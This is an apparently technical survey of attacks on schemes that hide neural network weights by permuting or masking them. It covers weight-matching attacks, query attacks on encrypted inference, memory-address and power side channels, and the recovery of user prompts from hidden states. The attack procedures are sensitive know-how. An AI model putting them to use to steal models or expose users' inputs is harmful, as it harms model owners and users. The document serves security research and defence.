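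ArrowMatch was tested against five published methods of disguising the weights of networks that run on an untrusted GPU beside a TEE. It found the right position for every row of BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, and for at least 99.98% of the rows of a vision transformer. TransLinkGuard, one of the five methods, only permutes the weights. When it protected a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, the attacker still made a copy that classified the sentiment of sentences with 94.95% accuracy, the same as a copy made from unprotected weights. With the labelled data but no access to the weights, the attacker reached 66.97%.

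Another of the five, TSQP, trains the private network to be less similar to the public one. This helped only slightly, since the thief's vision transformer still reached 86.77% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.76% when the weights were unprotected. Moving the private weights further from the public ones makes the owner's network less accurate.

### The attack on ShadowNet

Zhang and colleagues had already broken ShadowNet in 2023. Their attacker also had a public model and a small number of labels from the victim. The attacker analysed the disguise by hand, built a starting network from whatever the GPU exposed, and trained it on the labels.

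ShadowNet relies on its shuffle to hide which random filter it added to which true one, but a thief with a public model can easily test which filters belong together. In the earlier example with 76 stored filters, there are 76 × 75 = 5,700 ways to subtract one from another. The thief can compute all of these differences and keep the 64 that best match the directions of the public filters.

Zhang and colleagues report results for two networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, on four image datasets. On average, copies made from ShadowNet's weights were 4.98 times as accurate as copies made from labels alone, and copies made from unprotected weights were 5.01 times as accurate. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the copy made from ShadowNet's weights was 91.03% accurate, compared with 91.05% for the copy made from unprotected weights and 12.07% for the copy made from labels alone.

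They also measured how often the copy gave the same answer as the original, using five networks on the same four sets. Agreement was at least 89.5% in 18 of the 20 combinations. The other two, both with AlexNet, had 37.71% and 77.38% agreement.

Zhang and colleagues also used the ResNet-34 copy to infer whether a particular CIFAR-10 picture had been in the victim's training set. Their accuracy was 66.74%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a training set contains medical images, an owner who fails to protect the weights may expose patients.

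### Masking the rows

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called ArrowCloak, which changes the direction of each row before shuffling. The owner adds up the layer's rows with random coefficients to get one secret arrow v, and replaces each row wᵢ by

pᵢ·wᵢ + qᵢ·v

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from row to row. The GPU multiplies the input by these masked rows. The TEE multiplies the input by v once, subtracts the right multiple of the result from each output, and divides by pᵢ. On a computer with Intel's SGX, a widely used TEE, GPT-2 took 725 milliseconds per input, compared with 1,779 when it ran entirely inside the TEE. A thief using ArrowMatch was then only about 10% more accurate, on average, than one without access to the weights.

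Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this design too, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The design is weak because all the masks in a layer point along the same v. If each row had three numbers and v pointed along the third coordinate, the masks would change only the third number, and a thief could match the rows by the other two.

In practice v points in some other direction, but the thief can find it. Because v is the sum of many rows, the stored rows vary far more along v than along any other direction, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find this direction. In three transformers, Liu and colleagues found v's direction to within 0.032 degrees. They removed that direction from both the public and the stored rows, matched what was left with the Hungarian algorithm, and then estimated each row's pᵢ and the size of its mask to undo both.

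Their attack put 99.92% to 100% of rows in the right place in six tests with text, image-classification, segmentation and image-generation models. The recovered BERT gave the same answer as the original for 99.54% of test sentences, and the recovered image classifier did so for 94.39% of pictures. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds and, unlike ArrowMatch, needed no labelled data or queries.

Wang and colleagues based ArrowCloak's security on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving a large system of equations whose answers contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard, but proving ArrowCloak secure on that basis requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to look like LWE, which does not prove this.

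An owner could use many mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, whose masks can have up to 768 independent directions. The last column compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the arithmetic it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Mask directions | Rows put in the right place | Agreement with the original | Extra TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
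| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than chance. Masks with 512 directions protect the model, but at that point the TEE gains little by handing off the multiplications. The thief still recovers nearly all of the permutation, so it adds almost no protection. He fails because he cannot separate the mask from the fine-tuned weights in the masked directions and has to use the public model's values there.

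*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses masks. It adds dense masks to all the weights and generates the masks from a smaller set of numbers to reduce computation. The paper reports a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier methods, and an inference time 1.49 times the baseline. Liu and colleagues did not attack LoRO, but its masks also have low rank, the property that exposed ArrowCloak, so it needs to be tested against an attacker who looks for this structure.

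*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the usual ways of disguising weights in one algebraic form, derives a systematic attack on all combinations of them, and proposes two new operations to block it. This should be more useful than repairing one leak at a time, since ArrowCloak stopped the attack it was designed to stop but was broken by the next one.

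### Where matching stops working

All these attacks need the right public model. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained GPT-2 instead of the one the victim model came from, they put only 0.09% of the rows in the right place, which is close to blind guessing. The resulting copy was 51.83% accurate on a task with two possible answers. Wang and colleagues accept that simpler disguises, including permutations, may be good enough for a model trained from scratch. The owner of such a model still has to keep earlier versions secret, because a thief could use a leaked one just as well as a public model.

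Fake rows are a weak defence against matching. A row of random numbers is not close to any public row, so the thief can recognise it as fake. An owner could make fakes by slightly altering public rows, which would give the thief several plausible candidates for each position. But every extra row adds computation.

Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues matched whole rows whose numbers were still in order. Other kinds of shuffling would need different methods, and how well these would work depends on the scheme:

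- *Chaotic Weights* has so few keys that a thief could try each one and check whether the unshuffled layer resembles the public layer. He would not even have to run the network.
- DNNCloak shuffles the nine weights within each 3×3 kernel. A thief could sort the stored weights and the public kernel's weights by size and pair them up. This would work if fine-tuning had changed the weights by less than the gaps between them, and it would give him a way to solve each kernel separately.
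- If the owner shuffles both the rows and the columns, the thief cannot compare directions immediately, because the numbers within each row are also out of order. He could start with features that do not depend on order, such as each row's sorted values, and then refine both orders in turn.
- If the owner shuffles all 16.8 million weights of a layer individually, matching by size probably fails. So many weights have nearly the same value that fine-tuning changes their ranking. Pairing them by rank would mostly reproduce the public model, which the thief already has.

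### Sending chosen inputs to a layer

Kim and Lee attack a different arrangement, in which the model stays on the owner's server and a customer tries to steal it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but this is slow for a whole network. In SAFHIRE, the main design they attack, the server therefore computes only the linear layers. The customer decrypts each layer's outputs, applies f, encrypts the results and sends them back.

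The customer sees the outputs of every layer and could calculate the weights from them. To prevent this, the server puts the outputs in a secret order before returning them. The customer can still apply f to the shuffled outputs.

Kim and Lee's attack uses inputs that are all zeros except for a single 1. If the 1 is in position i, Wx is column i of W. In the earlier example, with the outputs of rows 1 and 3 swapped, the input (1, 0, 0) returns (4, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 4). Sorting either result gives 0, 1, 4, so the customer learns which weights are in the column but not which row each belongs to. If the layer adds a bias, these numbers include it, and an input of all zeros returns the bias alone. A layer with d inputs therefore takes d + 1 queries.

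The encryption also adds noise to the outputs, but this noise cannot hide the weights. The correct outputs are evenly spaced values, and decryption works only if the noise is less than half the spacing between them, so the customer can remove the noise by rounding whenever the service works correctly. For example, if the correct outputs are whole numbers and the customer receives (4.2, −0.3, 0.9), rounding gives exactly (4, 0, 1).

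Kim and Lee used real encryption software to recover the sorted columns of all 21 convolution layers of a ResNet-20, with 5,712 queries and no errors. In simulations they did the same for 600 convolution layers in eight larger image networks and for 37 layers of a vision transformer. Drawing a new output order for every query didn't stop the attack, because sorting removes any order.

In later layers, the server also undoes the previous layer's permutation before computing, so the customer does not know which column he is getting. If this permutation stays the same, his queries still cover every column once. If it changes with each query, he gets a random column each time and must keep querying until he has seen them all. Kim and Lee estimate that this takes about 5,400 queries for ResNet-20's widest layer, which has 576 inputs.

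Kim and Lee claim to recover only the sorted columns, but SAFHIRE appears to reveal more when its permutations stay fixed for a session. In the example, the three unsorted replies are (4, 0, 1), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Written side by side as columns, they form the matrix W with rows 1 and 3 swapped. The server undoes this swap at the start of the next layer, so the customer would recover that layer with its columns swapped in the same way. This matched shuffle gives correct answers without a key. A customer who queried every layer under the same permutations could assemble a working copy. This follows from the algebra of the protocol, and Kim and Lee do not report building such a copy.

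SAFHIRE's designers had argued that noise and shuffling together provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal. Kim and Lee object that differential privacy limits how well someone can distinguish two inputs to the same model, whereas keeping weights secret means that nobody can distinguish two models given the same input. In any case, noise that a customer can round away does not provide differential privacy.

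The server could add more noise than correct decryption allows. With noise at 100 times that limit, Kim and Lee could still identify all 20 test networks, and the networks' predictions hardly changed. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but the accuracy of ResNet-20 also fell from 82.2% to 59.0%. Even then, a customer who repeated each query five times and averaged the replies reduced his error from 0.92 to 0.38.

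The leaked column norms helped Kim and Lee train a better imitation of the victim network, but norms from an unrelated network helped nearly as much. With 5,000 queries, the imitation reached 71.58% without norms, 74.66% with the victim's norms and 74.02% with the unrelated network's. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing what a trained network's norms generally look like, which is not secret.

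Only part of this carries over to shuffled memory. A thief who copies the memory already has the exact weights, so he needs neither queries nor rounding. Changing the secret order periodically would not remove the permutation invariants, just as new output orders did not protect the server. The query attack would work on an accelerator only if the user could control or observe the inputs and outputs of individual layers. On an ordinary accelerator, he chooses only the network's first input and sees only its final output.

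### What a retraining test proves

DNNCloak passed its retraining test, and ShadowNet passed a similar one before Zhang and colleagues broke it. Wang and colleagues' experiments show how misleading a pass can be, because they tried both retraining and matching on the same protected weights. These are the results for TransLinkGuard, which only permutes:

| Network and task | Retrained as stored | Matched first | Labels only | Unprotected weights |
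|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 5.37% | 89.89% | 44.08% | 92.76% |
| Vision transformer, food pictures | 2.38% | 85.56% | 36.25% | 91.49% |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.92% | 91.74% | 55.28% | 91.86% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), sentiment | 50.92% | 94.95% | 66.97% | 94.95% |

The attacker got a nearly perfect copy of the network once he had put the shuffled weights back in order. When he retrained from the weights while they were still shuffled, he did worse than without them, so a test based on retraining alone would make the permutation look excellent.

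Retraining fails to undo a shuffle because it changes each weight a little at a time and never moves one to another position. To restore a shuffled layer, it would have to gradually turn nearly every weight into a different one, using only a small amount of data. A failed test therefore shows only that retraining does not work with that amount of data, not that the order is hard to find.

When retraining succeeds, as it did against Pan and colleagues' scheme, the result is hard to interpret unless the designer also trains a network on the same data without the stolen weights. A useful test would also include a thief who knows the scheme and tries to undo the shuffle before retraining.

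### Training a network by reordering its weights

A thief without a public model could use labelled data to search for a good order of the weights instead of adjusting their values. Qiu and Suda (2020) showed in *Train-by-Reconnect* that such a search is possible, although they were studying how networks learn, not attacking a protected model. They started with random weights and trained the network normally for some steps. Then they rearranged the original values entering each neuron to match the size ranking of the trained weights. The position with the largest trained weight received the largest original value. They repeated this until training ended, so the finished network contained only its original random numbers in a new order.

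These networks were nearly as accurate as networks trained the usual way. Much of what a network learns can therefore lie in the positions of its weights, which supports the idea behind shuffling. But the experiment also shows that training can guide a search through an enormous number of orders. A thief could use any order that gives good answers, not just the original.

We can't tell from Qiu and Suda's experiment how much stolen weights would help a thief, because they used ordinary training sets, and a thief with that much data could train his own network. Their method also worked with random numbers, so a layer whose weights were shuffled individually may help him little more than random numbers with the same histogram. A layer shuffled only by whole rows is more useful to him, because the weights within each row are still in their trained order and he has far fewer positions to find.

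## Can watching the device reveal the permutation?

The attacks described so far use either the network's outputs or weights copied from memory. A device also leaks information while it runs. An attacker who probes the memory bus sees which addresses the chip reads, and one who measures the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic radiation can work out what it is calculating. Either attacker may learn the secret order without searching through the possible orders.

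### Addresses that give away the order

To read from memory, a chip sends an address over one set of wires and receives the data over another. Ordinary memory encryption covers only the data, as Che and Wang point out, so an attacker can still read the addresses.

Suppose a matrix has four rows, and the owner stores row 3 at address 1, row 1 at address 2, row 4 at address 3 and row 2 at address 4. If the chip fetches the rows in their true order, it reads addresses 2, 4, 1 and 3. An attacker who records this sequence can recover the original matrix by reading a stolen copy in the same order. The attacker needs to watch only one run, however many orders are possible.

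The chip can avoid this by reading addresses 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order and sorting internally. The address sequence is then the same for all 24 possible orders. If the owner has shuffled only rows, the chip doesn't need space for the whole matrix. It can multiply each row by the input as the row arrives and put the result in the right place in a short on-chip list. But it has to complete this list before writing it to memory. If it wrote each result straight to its final address, it would write to addresses 3, 1, 4 and 2 in that order, which would reveal the permutation.

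Sorting on the chip is harder when a scheme scatters weights across a whole layer, as *Chaotic Weights* does. A layer of 512 × 512 kernels with nine one-byte weights each takes 2.25 MiB. A chip without that much free memory might fetch each kernel when it needs it, and an attacker could then work out S and τ from a few of those addresses. With Goldstein and colleagues' optional swaps, the attacker could read the key bit by bit. For example, seeing the chip read filter 17's address when it needs filter 3 would reveal that the owner had swapped them. It is unclear whether their proposed hardware would fetch filters this way.

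### Layer boundaries and sizes

Reading the weights in address order still reveals the network's structure, because an accelerator writes each layer's outputs to memory and reads them back as inputs to the next layer. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe how an attacker uses this:

1. He waits until the chip first reads an address it has just written to. This read marks the start of the next layer.
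2. He counts the addresses the chip wrote to before that point, which gives the number of outputs, and the weight addresses it read.
3. He looks for layer dimensions that fit these numbers.

For example, suppose the first layer of a network takes a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, and the attacker counts 432 weights and 16,384 outputs. If the layer has k × k kernels and n output channels, then 3·k²·n = 432, so k²·n = 144 and k must be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Each output channel is a square picture, so 16,384/n must be a square number, which leaves only 3, 6 and 12. With k = 6 or 12, the output would be 64 or 128 pixels wide, and an ordinary convolution does not enlarge a picture that much. The layer must therefore have 3 × 3 kernels and 16 output channels.

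Liu and colleagues simulated this attack on four networks with four to eight layers, and at most eight complete structures fitted each one. The attacker can train all of them and keep the best. In *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, Weerasena and Mishra (2023) also use memory accesses to recover the structure of image networks running on accelerators that reuse data to save work.

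Shuffling can't prevent this, because moving data to other addresses doesn't change how much data there is, and the chip still reads back what it has written. Che and Wang add that the rate of memory accesses distinguishes types of layer. In their tests, convolution layers made 95.25 accesses per millisecond, while pooling layers, which shrink each channel by summarising neighbouring values, made 31.52.

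Some accelerators also skip zeros when they write outputs, and this can reveal the weights themselves. Suppose one weight is −2, the bias is 6 and all the other inputs are zero. The output f(−2x + 6) is positive until x reaches 3, and then zero. An attacker who raises x until the output disappears from the bus learns that the weight is −1/3 times the bias. He chose which input to raise, so he also knows the weight's position. A secret storage order does not prevent this, because the chip has to multiply each input by the right weight.

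### Hiding the structure

Besides shuffling the weights, DNNCloak has three measures against an attacker who watches the addresses. One of them, the layer divider, splits a convolution layer into sublayers. Each sublayer also reads the outputs of the one before, so the attacker sees layer boundaries that the original network does not have. With an average of 32 sublayers per layer, the number of structures that could explain AlexNet's memory accesses rises from 24 to 1.28 × 10^13. A network trained with the extra sublayers reached only 0.91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 57.30% for the original structure.

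The layer shrinker keeps a randomly chosen share of each layer's outputs in an on-chip buffer of 16 or 32 KB, so the attacker counts too few of them. The layer obfuscator adds dummy accesses to pooling layers to make them look as busy as convolutions. The first two measures together increased memory cycles by 6% to 28% in four test networks, and all three increased them by 26% on average. Che and Wang expected the dummy accesses to have little effect because pooling takes little of the running time, but from these figures they appear to account for a good part of the overhead.

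The layer divider may also have a weakness that Che and Wang did not test. All the sublayers of a layer use the same kernels, which the chip keeps to avoid fetching them again. Apart from the network's input, kernels are the only data that the chip reads but never writes. An attacker could therefore look for the moments when the chip starts reading new kernels, which would mark the true layer boundaries.

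Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that broke ArrowCloak, instead move data to new addresses while the network is running. They use an oblivious shuffle, which accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the permutation. In the simplest version, the chip reads a list into its own memory in address order, rearranges it, and writes it back in address order. It also re-encrypts the list, since an attacker could otherwise follow each value to its new address. Liu and colleagues use the Melbourne shuffle, which needs on-chip space proportional only to the square root of the list's length.

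To save time, they shuffle only 64 to 512 addresses around each layer boundary, starting at a random moment before it. The attacker can recognise the shuffle, so he knows that a boundary is close, but he doesn't know exactly where it is and so has to consider many more combinations of layer sizes. To make his work harder, the owner also scrambles all the addresses once in advance, and the chip adds dummy accesses so that it reads and writes every shuffled address once. Liu and colleagues note that the advance scrambling alone would not stop the attack.

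Using all three techniques increased the number of memory accesses by an average of 4.48% for 64 addresses and 39.34% for 512. The number of possible structures grew exponentially with the number of addresses shuffled. The general solution, oblivious RAM, hides the whole access pattern but turns each access into at least log N accesses for a memory with N addresses.

Che and Wang object that Liu and colleagues' design leaves reads after writes visible and needs a table of addresses too large for the chip. The first objection is partly right, because the chip shuffles once per layer boundary and an attacker who recognises the shuffles can still count the layers. The second does not seem to apply, because Liu and colleagues calculate the new addresses with a cipher instead of looking them up.

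### Reading weights from power consumption

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it processes, because changing a bit takes energy. In correlation power analysis, the attacker runs the device on many known inputs and records its power consumption. He then guesses different values for a weight and, for each guess, predicts how many bits will be 1 in the product of the weight and each input. The guess whose predictions best match the recordings is probably right.

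For example, let the inputs be 1, 2 and 3. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 10 and 15, or 101, 1010 and 1111 in binary, which contain two, two and four ones. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 6 and 9, or 11, 110 and 1001, which contain two ones each. If the device uses more power for the third input than for the others, the weight is more likely to be 5 than 3. A real attack needs many more inputs because the rest of the chip adds noise.

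*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues) used timing and electromagnetic radiation to reverse-engineer neural networks. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the attack with power measurements of a small ARM processor. It used 100 recordings to recover every weight of a network with 32 inputs, 10 hidden units and 5 outputs.

Storing the weights in a secret order doesn't stop an attacker who can record the device's power use. If the device unshuffles the weights before computing, it multiplies them in their true order, and the attacker can recover them from the recording without access to the memory. If the device reorders the inputs instead, he can vary one input at a time and see when the power changes, which shows him where the owner stored the weight for that input. He can repeat the measurement as often as he likes because the order never changes.

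The attack is harder on chips that do many multiplications at once, because the attacker sees only their combined power consumption. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built a circuit whose units simultaneously multiply the same input by different weights. About 20,000 recordings were enough for the attack with one unit, but with eight or more, no correct weight stood out even after 100,000. In noise-free simulations, the limit was about 15 units.

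An attacker could get around this with a small probe that picks up radiation from only a few units. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack called BarraCUDA that recovered convolution weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. Parallel hardware therefore protects mainly against measurements of the whole chip. Small devices that multiply only a few numbers at a time need another defence.

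### A new order for every run

One such defence is to change the order of the multiplications before every run. With the weights 2, −1 and 5, each weight comes first in only a third of the recordings, so an attacker who compares recordings at the first multiplication mixes up three different weights.

Ganesan and colleagues assume that an attacker must record every possible order, which would take about 4 × 10^78 years for one neuron with 64 weights at 1,000 recordings per second. This estimate is much too high, because each weight comes first in one of every 64 recordings, whatever the order of the others. Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate of about 47 million recordings for a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons. That many recordings is still impractical, but it is far fewer than the 1.3 trillion possible orders of just 15 multiplications.

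Shuffling in software more than doubled the average running time of seven models that Ganesan and colleagues tested, and one took 271% longer. They therefore designed BlackJack, a small circuit inside the processor that generates the order. It divides the multiplications into groups and gives each group a counter. To order ten multiplications with two groups, it starts one counter at 0 and the other at 5. At each step, it picks a counter at random, selects the multiplication with that counter's number, and increases the counter by one. This allows 252 orders instead of 3,628,800, but the circuit doesn't have to store a shuffled list.

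The full design has 16 groups. Including a random number generator, it adds 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power consumption and 0.56% to the average running time. Ganesan and colleagues tested its effect on a real processor by loading shuffled orders in advance. With the weights they recovered from 200 recordings, a digit-recognition network was 11.7% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the original. Using 1,000 recordings made no difference.

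A more patient attacker might do better. The first multiplication for a neuron always uses one of the same 16 weights, so each of these comes first in one of every 16 recordings, however large the layer is. BlackJack also shuffles the order of the neurons, which makes the recordings even harder to interpret, but the same limit of 16 applies. Ganesan and colleagues base their estimates of attack time only on the total number of orders, so they don't account for either limit.

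### When the shuffle itself leaks

Software usually generates the new order with the Fisher-Yates shuffle, which goes through a list from the last item to the second. For the item at position i, counting from 0, it draws a random number r, divides r by i + 1, and swaps the item with the one at position j, where j is the remainder.

The division reveals the order. The processor that Ganesan and colleagues used has no division circuit, so it divides in many small steps. The time and power these steps take depend on the numbers. The attacker knows the divisor, since it decreases by one each time. Ganesan and colleagues trained a program that identified r from a single recording with 100% accuracy. An attacker can then calculate every swap, put the pieces of each recording back in their original order, and continue as if the device had not shuffled them.

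Puškáč and colleagues propose a masked version for processors without special hardware. For each divisor n, the device stores a secret number s and its inverse s⁻¹, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The device draws a second random number r' and divides r·s + r'·n by n to get the remainder t. It then multiplies t by s⁻¹ and finds the remainder of that product modulo n using subtraction instead of division.

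For example, let n = 7, s = 3, s⁻¹ = 5, r = 10 and r' = 4. The ordinary shuffle divides 10 by 7 and keeps the remainder, j = 3. The masked version divides 30 + 28 = 58 by 7 and keeps the remainder, t = 2. It then calculates 2 × 5 = 10 and subtracts 7, which again gives 3. An attacker may learn 58 and 2 from the division, but he doesn't know s.

The mask fails when t is 0, because j is then 0 whatever s is. Puškáč and colleagues accept that an attacker can read t, so he could select the runs in which t is 0 for the first swap, knowing that the device multiplies the first input last in those runs. He might also find the other secret numbers one at a time, since they stay the same from run to run and he could check each guess against his recordings. For 20 inputs, Puškáč and colleagues count about 2^45 combinations, but he would have only 126 values to try if he could test each number separately.

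The experiment by Puškáč and colleagues does not settle this, because they tested ordinary power analysis and did not try to recover the order from the masked shuffle. They used an ARM Cortex-M4 processor and a small network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. A few hundred recordings were enough to find a weight without protection, but 50,000 were not enough with it. The attack still found the correct sign, but they think this is because most of the numbers in the calculation were positive, and both weights they report on were positive too. The number of neurons in each layer was still visible in the recordings.

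A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs ran 4% slower with the masked version than with the ordinary Fisher-Yates shuffle, and a layer with 1,000 of each ran 0.49% slower. The relative overhead is smaller for the larger layer because it needs a hundred times as many multiplications, but the list to shuffle is only ten times as long. Compared with no shuffling, the overhead was 4% to 10%, far less than the 101% average that Ganesan and colleagues measured for software shuffling. One reason is that Puškáč and colleagues draw one order per layer and use it for every neuron, while Ganesan and colleagues' software draws a new one for each neuron.

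### Fixed and fresh orders together

Storing the weights in a fixed shuffled order hides the permutation from someone watching memory addresses only if the chip always fetches the weights in a sequence that doesn't depend on the secret permutation. A fixed order does not protect against power measurements. Only changing the order of operations on each run makes those harder to interpret, but this does not protect weights copied from memory.

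An owner who expects attackers to copy the memory and measure the power therefore needs both orders, but combining them can create a new leak. On an accelerator with external memory, the chip must not fetch the weights in the fresh order, because an attacker who recorded the addresses along with the power could use them to put the power measurements back in order. The chip would instead have to fetch a block of weights in address order and randomise the multiplications only within that block. With 64 weights per block, each multiplication can occur at only 64 different moments, however large the layer is. A small on-chip memory therefore also limits how well a fresh order can hide the weights.

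## Why does shuffling the weights leave user inputs exposed?

If a device restores the weights to their original order before computing, it never applies the secret permutation to the input, so shuffling does not hide the input. A device that computes with shuffled weights has to reorder the input to match, which hides the order of the input values but not the values themselves. Some designs hide inputs or activations well, but they use random masks to do so, and the permutation contributes little. Lee and colleagues write that shuffling does not keep inputs confidential, without distinguishing between these cases.

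### The path of an input through an accelerator

Suppose a hospital's device classifies an X-ray. The accelerator reads the X-ray and the first layer's shuffled weights from off-chip memory. It restores the order of the weights on the chip, multiplies, and writes the activations back to off-chip memory for the next layer if they don't fit on the chip. Unless the owner adds encryption, the X-ray, the diagnosis and any activations written there are stored in plain form. An attacker who freezes the memory or probes the bus can copy the X-ray without knowing anything about the network.

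Sometimes the thief finds only the activations, for example because the device has already overwritten the picture. The activations of an early convolution layer still look like the picture, since each output value depends on a small window around the same position. Shuffling the weights doesn't change this. In a fully connected layer, someone who knows the weights can often calculate the input from the outputs. With the earlier example matrix W and the outputs (7, 9, 6), solving three equations gives the input (1, 2, 3). Shuffling hinders this calculation, because the thief doesn't know W.

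But an attacker can also learn to reconstruct inputs without the weights. *On the Importance of Encrypting Deep Features* (Ni, Huttunen and Rahtu, 2021) tested this on networks that recognise the same person on different cameras. The attacker saw only a network's final activations, but could run the network on his own pictures. He used the resulting pairs of pictures and activations to train a second network to turn activations back into pictures. The reconstructed people were recognisable, though not exact, and a simpler network could predict their visible attributes much better than by guessing. The attacker's task was made harder because he trained on different photographs from those used to train the victim's network. Early activations should reveal more than final ones, which are a compressed summary of the picture.

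Anyone who can use a shuffled accelerator and read its memory can collect the same kind of pairs, because the authorised device computes correctly for them too.

The evidence is stronger for language models, where an attacker can recover the exact text. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, start from hidden states, the lists of activations that a model computes for each token. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the attacker can proceed one token at a time:

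1. He runs the model on every possible first token and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the first one he observed.
2. He adds every possible second token to the first and compares the results with the second hidden state.
3. He continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

With a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, the attacker needs at most V × N trials to recover the prompt, instead of V^N. Trying likely tokens first avoids most of these trials. The attacker then tries about 100 tokens per position on average, and recovers a 50-token prompt in about two minutes.

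Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts with Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using hidden states from six layers between the 1st and the 26th. They recovered every Gemma prompt exactly, and at least 99.7% of the Llama prompts at every layer, so the attack isn't limited to early layers. The attacker needs a way to run the model. A thief who can't unshuffle the weights could still try candidates on the device itself and read the resulting hidden states from memory, though more slowly.

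An attacker may not need all the activations. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines models that keep a running summary of the conversation, called a recurrent state. The paper's attack used a random 0.149% of a Granite model's state to identify a private condition mentioned in the conversation. It was 68.8% accurate in one run and 82.8% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Measurement noise reduced the accuracy, to between 36.9% and 41.7% at the higher of two reported levels.

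### Reordered inputs

When an untrusted GPU multiplies by shuffled weights, it receives the input x reordered as Q^T x, with all the values still there. If a network takes a patient's age, pulse and temperature as inputs, and the GPU receives 110, 38.9 and 71, an observer can easily tell which is which.

Convolutions hide even less, because the device can reorder only the channels, not the pixels within them. A colour photograph arrives with its red, green and blue channels in a different order, and an X-ray, which has one channel, arrives unchanged. A fully connected layer lets the owner scramble the pixels, but every picture is scrambled in the same order. Li and Lo exploited this weakness in image ciphers.

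The reordered input also reveals the permutation. An attacker who submits the input (1, 2, 3, …, n) and sees what the GPU receives can learn the complete column order. If the list begins 3, 1, the first stored column is column 3 of the true matrix and the second is column 1. A single input is enough, even for 4,096 columns with 4,096! possible orders.

In the earlier example, the owner swapped columns 1 and 2 of W and stored the rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 0). The attacker submits (1, 2, 3) and sees (2, 1, 3), so he swaps the first two stored columns back and recovers W. The leak that exposes a user's input therefore also exposes the owner's weights.

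The attacker can use any input he knows whose values are all different, even if he didn't choose it. If the input format has fewer possible values than there are columns, he needs more than one input. For 4,096 columns, he needs two inputs if the values are eight-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values, just as Jolfaei and colleagues needed two pictures. In a binarised network, where each input value is +1 or −1, he needs 12 inputs.

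To carry out this attack, someone must know a layer's true input and see the reordered version. A customer who owns a phone or computer with a TEE and an untrusted GPU can do both for the first layer. With an in-memory chip, a customer can submit an input but can't see it reordered without probing the chip. An accelerator that restores its weights never reorders the input, so the input is completely exposed but can't be used to work out the permutation.

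In later layers the attacker can't choose the inputs, but he can compare what leaves the GPU with what comes back. Suppose the GPU returns the activations (6, 9, 7) to the TEE, and the TEE sends (9, 7, 6) for the next layer. The attacker can see that the TEE moved the second number to first place, the third to second and the first to third. This is the only reordering he lacks between the two layers, and he learns it without knowing the true order on either side. If f has turned several values into zero, he can't tell them apart, but other inputs will produce zeros in other places. If the TEE also secretly rescales the values, he has to match them by how they rise and fall together over many inputs.

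### Fresh orders and masks

To change the input order for every run, the TEE would also have to give the GPU a newly shuffled copy of all the weights, because the input order has to match the order of the stored columns. An attacker could then no longer use the order he learned from his own input to unscramble another user's. The weights would still be exposed, since he could copy them in the same run in which he submitted his input. He could also still see the values of every user's input.

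Masks like ShadowNet's hide the input values themselves. The TEE adds random numbers to the input and later subtracts their effect. If it draws a new mask each time, uniformly from the whole range of a number format that wraps around at its limit, every masked list is equally likely whatever the input was, so the masked list reveals neither the values nor their order to the GPU.

Reusing a mask removes this protection. Suppose the TEE always adds (10, 40, 20) and then swaps the first two numbers. The GPU receives (40, 10, 20) for the input (0, 0, 0) and (42, 11, 23) for (1, 2, 3). Subtracting the first result from the second gives (2, 1, 3), so the attacker can again recover the permutation.

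Masks that are merely related to each other can also fail. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that saves time by mixing each mask from K secret lists of numbers. The attacker submits slightly more than K inputs of all zeros, so the GPU receives only the permuted masks. From these he calculates a filter that removes every later mask made from the same lists, without learning the lists.

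What a design masks depends on whom it is meant to protect. ShadowNet, which protects only the model, leaves the first input unmasked. ConvShatter, the design in *MirageNet*, masks the first input, but it too does so to protect the model, and *MirageNet* assumes that attackers have no access to users' private inputs. The easiest way to fix the mismatch between ConvShatter's stored correction and its new masks would be to use the same mask every time, but that would allow the subtraction attack.

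### Private inference with permuted hidden states

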